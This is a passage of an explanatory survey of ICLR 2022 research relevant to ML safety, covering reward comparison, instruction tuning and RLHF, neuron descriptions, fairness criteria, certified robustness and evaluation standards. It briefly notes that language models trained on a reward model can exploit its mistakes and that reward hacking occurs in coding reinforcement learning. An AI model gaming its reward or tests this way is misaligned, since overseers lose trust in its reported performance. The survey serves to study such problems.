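| Balls, numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm, numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

For the robot arm, EPIC rated the preference-based reward as the better of the two, although the policy trained on it earned less than half as much as the policy trained on the other. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. The preferences came from the true reward, so the experiment does not test the effect of inconsistent human judgments. DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment, and it works poorly where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward.

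Wulfe and colleagues wrote that comparing rewards reliably is critical for giving intelligent systems objectives aligned with human intentions. Of the papers in this section, theirs is closest in subject to the study of reward misspecification.

### Instruction tuning

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so it may continue a user's question with another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, to make the model also follow instructions it hasn't seen.

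Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 types of task, such as translation and judging the sentiment of reviews, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They always tested the resulting model, called FLAN, on a type of task left out of its training. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

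Models trained on the same tasks without instructions did substantially worse. On unfamiliar tasks, instruction tuning helped the two largest models but harmed those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters that matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task outside T0's training. Their method also helped a model with 3 billion parameters, contrary to what the Google team's results would suggest. They offered two possible reasons, a different method of initial training and more varied prompts, which 36 volunteers had helped to write. Varied prompts may also make models less sensitive to wording, which is a problem for ordinary users. When the researchers gave GPT-3 one reasoning task in ten different wordings, its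 accuracy was roughly at chance for nine of them.

Both groups presented their work as research on generalisation, the ability to cope with new tasks. In March 2022, outside the conference, OpenAI presented similar training as alignment research. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the usual training objective is misaligned, because predicting text from the internet is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

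The method has three steps. First, people write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate those answers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The 40 contractors who supplied this feedback preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

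Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers. Against a baseline trained only on the written answers, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN version 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. The academic datasets include many tasks with short, easily checked answers, but only 3.5% of customers' requests were for classification, while 45.6% were for text generation.

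These figures measure what a small group of people liked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general. Their reward model is also a proxy for those preferences, so a language model trained on it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Instruction tuning followed by training on human preferences became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, most visibly with ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 developers had added extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding, where much of the recent reward hacking occurs.

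### Robustness to unfamiliar images

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* is the paper on ICLR's list about recognising cartoons and paintings. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The paper's method adds a second description of the image, made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary that another network learned.

The ML Safety Newsletter, which counted the paper as safety work, reports that the method improved a model trained on the photographs in ImageNet, raising its accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition, a collection of cartoons, origami, paintings and toys, from 33.0% to 44.8%. This removes about 18% of the errors, but the model is still wrong more than half the time. According to the newsletter, the reason for the improvement is unclear. One possibility is that a fixed vocabulary loses fine texture, which differs between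 a photograph and a drawing, and keeps more of the shape.

### Describing neurons in words

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes in words what a single neuron in an image network responds to. Earlier automatic methods chose from a fixed list of labels, so they could find only what researchers had thought to include.

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly and marks the regions responsible. It then looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

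log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

*E* is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as *d*, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.2, penalizes vague phrases.

One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals. Suppose, using invented figures, that people would describe its regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.05. For neurons in general, the two descriptions have probabilities 0.08 and 0.001. The scores are then −1.80 and −1.61, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

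Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 descriptions that online workers wrote for 20,000 neurons. On four networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than the older methods' did, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25 for the best older method. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

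The researchers used MILAN to audit networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, and found neurons that responded to faces anyway. They also used it to edit a classifier that relied on text in images because the text corresponded to the correct label in its training data. After they deleted neurons that MILAN had described as responding to text, the classifier did better on test images with misleading text. Both uses would help a developer find and remove something a network should not have learned.

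MILAN's descriptions are incomplete because the images that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about its weaker responses or its role in the rest of the network. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, adds that MILAN's dependence on its own labelled dataset limits its use on other tasks.

### Been Kim's invited talk

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, argued in the abstract of her ICLR talk, *Beyond interpretability*, that building tools to explain AI models is not enough, and that researchers should also "study AI machines as scientific objects, in isolation and with humans". She expected such study to provide principles for the tools, and eventually a language through which people could learn from AI systems. The abstract is about working with AI and does not mention alignment.

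Kim's main example, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), was a game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move struck commentators as very strange but changed the course of the game. Kim described human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping regions. She placed this move in the part that only the machine has, and said that a shared language would enlarge the overlap.

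Some of the work Kim presented examined networks on their own. People see a whole triangle when only its corners are visible, and she and her colleagues found that networks do something similar, but only after they have learned to generalise through training.

Researchers can use another method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), to look for human concepts inside a network. They collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and find the direction in the network's internal encoding that corresponds to it. They can then check whether a shift in that direction affects the network's prediction that an image shows a zebra. Kim's team also searched for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. The team found many of these concepts and showed when they appeared in training and in which part of the network.

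This is good evidence that people and machines share some concepts. It explains less about AlphaGo's strange move, because TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has already thought of and illustrated with examples.

Kim also reported an experiment in which people played a cooking game while a machine advised them. Some advice included its purpose, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce, and some was only an instruction. Errors in the advice did less harm when it included the purpose. When players received advice only while learning the game, flawed advice helped as much as perfect advice, provided both included the purpose. AIhub takes this as a sign that imperfect explanations can still be very useful. The result is also a warning for anyone checking whether a system is safe, because people may do well with a partly wrong explanation and have no reason to notice the error.

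## The workshops on socially responsible machine learning and on evaluation standards

The workshops on socially responsible machine learning and on evaluation standards ran at the same time for most of Friday 29 April 2022, the last day of the conference. The first covered models that discriminate, leak data or fail under attack. The second covered how far people can trust the results that machine-learning researchers report.

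### Socially Responsible Machine Learning

The twelve organisers were Anima Anandkumar, Beidi Chen, Zico Kolter, Bo Li, Dawn Song, Chaowei Xiao, Cihang Xie, Xinchen Yan, Hongyang Zhang, Huan Zhang, Xueru Zhang and Yuke Zhu. They gave three reasons for concern on the workshop's announcement page, ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. Models can inherit biases and discriminate against disadvantaged groups, attackers can deceive models or extract sensitive training data, and opaque predictions are hard to justify. In the call for papers (ICLR, 2022), they added that researchers mostly studied fairness, privacy and transparency separately, and that much of the theory was hard to apply to real systems.

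There were eight invited talks. Judy Hoffman spoke about bias in vision models, Diyi Yang about language software that handles dialects, Neil Gong about security, and Virginia Smith about privacy. Ziwei Liu, Anqi Liu and Marco Pavone (with Apoorva Sharma) discussed how models deal with unfamiliar data, and Aleksander Mądry discussed the importance of data.

The workshop accepted 28 papers, which ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2022) lists. By main subject, they divide as follows:

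| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise or corrupted data | 7 |
| Fairness between groups | 7 |
| Privacy and security | 5 |
| Explanations, and advice on how to reverse a decision | 5 |
| Other (incentives, control, the value of data, a training method) | 4 |

A few papers fit two rows, such as one on selecting applicants both fairly and privately. No paper dealt with alignment in the narrow sense. The closest was about training a controller together with a mathematical proof that it keeps a system stable, but in that work the designers had already stated the goal correctly.

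Three of the PAIR^2Struct workshop's subjects (privacy, interpretability and robustness) were also in the call for papers for the Socially Responsible Machine Learning workshop.

### Fairness criteria and mislabelled data

A fairness criterion is a statistical condition that a decision rule must meet across groups, such as men and women. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, a longer version of their workshop paper, asked which criteria still hold when the rule comes from biased data. They compared four:

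- Demographic parity: the rule accepts the same share of each group.
- True-positive parity: it accepts the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- False-positive parity: it accepts the same share of the unqualified people in each group.
- Equalized odds: both true-positive and false-positive parity hold.

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group would repay. In both groups the lender accepts 40 of the 50 good applicants and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so all four criteria hold. Now suppose an earlier loan officer wrongly recorded a random fifth of B's good applicants as bad.

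| Group B | In reality | In the mislabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Accepted good applicants | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Accepted bad applicants | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so the error can't affect it. The true-positive rate also stays the same, because the officer mislabelled accepted and rejected applicants in equal proportion. The false-positive rate rises because eight good applicants whom the lender accepted now count as false positives.

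A lender who wants equal false-positive rates would therefore set a stricter approval threshold for group B. If the lender then accepted 35 good and 5 bad applicants from B, the recorded rate would be 20%, the same as A's, but the real rate would be 10%. B's good applicants would be worse off than before.

Liao and Naghizadeh proved the general pattern for rules that accept everyone above a threshold score, and tested it on three datasets. Equalized odds includes the false-positive condition, so it generally fails too, though it looked fairly robust on one dataset of FICO credit scores. On the same data, a lender with no fairness criterion would have excluded Black applicants entirely even at fairly low levels of bias. But bias still does harm when a criterion is met. Under demographic parity, the threshold rises for both groups, and the lender turns away good customers.

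Other errors in the data have different effects. If officers wrongly label unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity and false-positive parity hold, but true-positive parity generally fails. If the scores themselves understate the disadvantaged group's ability, none of the criteria is robust in general. Anyone choosing a criterion for its robustness therefore needs to know what kind of error to expect, which may not be clear from the data alone.

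### Certified robustness

Researchers often test a classifier by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. A certificate is stronger evidence because it guarantees, for a given image and radius, that no change smaller than the radius will alter the classifier's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, so the same radius covers a large change to one pixel or a very faint change to the whole image.

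Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain certificates, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. The vote then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

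where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. If the vote is closer, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R falls to 0.64. The program estimates these probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

Noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, reduced this loss with ACES, a system that uses a smoothed network for images on which that network is confident and a more accurate ordinary network for the rest. The choice between the two also needs a certificate, because otherwise an attacker could change an image slightly so that it went to the unprotected network.

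The results on ImageNet photographs depend on how much uncertainty ACES tolerates before it switches to the ordinary network:

| Uncertainty threshold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network only) | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (smoothed network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, ACES is 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, but for 28.2% of the test images its answer is correct and provably stays correct under any change smaller than 1.0. It offers no such guarantee for the other 71.8%, and an attacker can choose to target those. The guarantee also does not cover changes that alter many pixels substantially but leave an object easy to recognise, such as a new camera angle.

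### People who game a classifier

People who know how a classifier works can change what it measures without changing what it is supposed to predict, much as an agent hacks a proxy reward. Most earlier research tried to make classifiers harder to game. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to make honest improvement more attractive. They presented closely related work at the workshop.

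In Jin and colleagues' model, each applicant has a real skill and an observable score. Studying raises both, but cheating raises only the score. The decision maker publishes the acceptance rule and any subsidies before the applicants choose what to do. They proved that an applicant who studies or cheats will raise the score exactly to the acceptance threshold, using whichever action raises it most per unit of cost.

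Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant is ten points short of acceptance and values it at $100. Each point costs $8 by studying and $5 by cheating, so the applicant cheats, for $50. If the decision maker subsidizes studying by $4 a point, the applicant studies instead, because each point now costs only $4 that way, and the higher score reflects real skill. The subsidy costs the decision maker $40, which can be worthwhile even for a selfish decision maker if it prevents enough wrong decisions.

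The model assumes that the decision maker knows what each action costs and achieves, and can subsidise studying without subsidising cheating. That is plausible for cheaper tutoring before a school admission test, but less so where the decision maker can't tell in advance which actions produce real improvement.

### The workshop on evaluation standards

Rishabh Agarwal, Stephanie Chan, Xavier Bouthillier, Caglar Gulcehre and Jesse Dodge organised the workshop *Setting up ML Evaluation Standards to Accelerate Progress* to propose standards that would help the field recognise real progress and promising new directions. According to ICLR (2022), this meant finding out which practices make results more or less reliable, and what would encourage researchers to follow the good ones.

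The ML Evaluation Standards Workshop's *Schedule* (2022) has seven invited talks. Thomas Wolf spoke about open evaluation at Hugging Face, Frank Schneider about comparing training algorithms, and Rotem Dror about automatic scores for summaries. Melanie Mitchell asked how to test whether a model understands abstract concepts, and Katherine Heller presented a framework for better evaluations. James Evans discussed sustained innovation, and Corinna Cortes the inconsistency of peer review. Three panels took up much of the remaining time:

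- Reproducibility and Rigor in ML, with Dror, Schneider, Sara Hooker, Koustuv Sinha and Gaël Varoquaux
- Slow vs Fast Science, with Evans, Chelsea Finn, Michela Paganini, Russ Poldrack and Oriol Vinyals
- Incentives for Better Evaluation, with Cortes, Yoshua Bengio, Kyunghyun Cho and John Langford

The organisers promised a short report on the findings. Their website, ML Evaluation Standards Workshop (2022), still describes the report as planned and lists no finished version, so it may never have appeared.

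### Whether benchmark results carry over

*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) distinguished a task, such as answering questions about a text, from a learning problem, which is a single dataset with a single scoring method. Researchers measure performance on the learning problem but usually care about the task. External validity is the extent to which a result on one learning problem carries over to others.

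Liao and colleagues collected cases where test scores were misleading. Models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles did poorly on Reddit posts and newspaper articles. On some reading tests, models could often find the right answer without seeing the question. BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, has sometimes ranked systems differently from human judges, so a system with a higher score can produce worse translations.

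They recommended that people who build benchmarks look for such shortcuts, try simple methods first, and run the best existing models on both the new benchmark and older ones. Only one of four major datasets for finding text in photographs had come with that last comparison. They also asked developers to test on several datasets and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. They wanted reviewers to enforce this because authors have an interest in making strong claims.

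Single benchmarks can still be useful despite this argument. As models improved on ImageNet, they also improved on many other image tasks. But nobody could predict when gains would carry over, because there was no good measure of how similar two datasets or tasks are. Liao and colleagues listed this among their open problems.

### Testing the test

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to detect weak attacks by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it:

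1. Take an image and the largest change an attacker may make to it. Create some copies with smaller changes and at least one with a change of exactly the maximum size.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with one that perfectly separates the slightly changed copies from the maximally changed ones. Each maximally changed copy is now an adversarial example by construction.
3. Run the original attack on this modified network and record how often it succeeds over many images. The pass mark is 95%.
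4. Try random changes as well. If they succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. One defence's original evaluation had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack, but its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because of an error in the evaluation code. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and let the attack run longer, accuracy fell to 1% or less.

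Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but the evaluators had run it with the wrong labels. In the other, the test was too easy because random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing the test is not conclusive either, since four of the stronger attacks failed it although they had broken the defences. Every defence in the study was breakable, so the study can't show how often the test would cast doubt on a defence that works.

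### Standards for experiments, and who should judge them

Dennis Ulmer and six co-authors won the workshop's Outstanding Paper Award, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's *ML Evaluation Standards Workshop* (2022), for guidance on the whole process from collecting data to publication. In a revised version, Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, distinguished two goals. An experiment is replicable if someone with the same code and data can obtain nearly the same numbers. It is reproducible if the publication gives enough detail for others to find the same pattern without them. Their main standards are:

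- Data: document what the data represent and how the researchers processed them, keep test data separate from the rest, and publish each annotator's labels as well as the combined ones.
- Code and models: publish the code, the evaluation scripts and the model's predictions, and report which settings the researchers tried and how they chose among them.
- Experiments: train each model several times from different random starting points, and test whether differences are statistically significant.

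Most of these practices already existed, and Ulmer and colleagues contributed by collecting them in one usable list. They acknowledged that privacy, law or file size can prevent researchers from sharing data. They also warned that a separate test set loses value over time because people keep adjusting their methods to score better on it.

Standards have little effect if reviewers don't apply them. In *Strengthening Subcommunities*, Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022) argued that the major conferences had grown too big to review papers well. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Reviewers also use the same form for every kind of work, so they may reject a study of how networks learn because it doesn't improve a benchmark score.

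Peng and colleagues proposed letting smaller fields set their own criteria and choose their own reviewers. A field could start with a workshop and then ask for a place in the main call for papers, found its own conference, or run its own track within a large one. NeurIPS had just created such a track for datasets and benchmarks. For years before that, it had accepted fewer than five papers annually that proposed new datasets. In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) similarly proposed a dedicated subject area and a best-paper award for experiments that explain how models learn.

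This would suit a young field such as alignment, whose papers often don't fit the usual criteria. But Peng and colleagues saw a risk that separate fields would miss each other's ideas and dismiss outside criticism. Fewer mainstream researchers might then read alignment work or find its mistakes.

### Why the methods bear on safety claims

The workshop on evaluation standards was about the reliability of research claims. Safety claims depend on the same kind of evidence, although dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, were not on the programme. If testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, the model may be safe or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Planting a known fault and checking whether the testers find it would help distinguish these cases. External validity also matters, because a model that behaves well in one test may behave differently in ordinary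 use.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how a benchmark can lose its value. Developers used it widely to measure progress, and OpenAI also tracked that progress under its Preparedness Framework, which guides its safety decisions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

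OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set). Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model could pass none of the faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The models OpenAI checked had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and could reproduce details from memory.

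Bad tests understate a model's ability, while memorised answers overstate it. Understating is usually the more dangerous error in safety decisions, because a developer might release a model without the precautions it needs.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.
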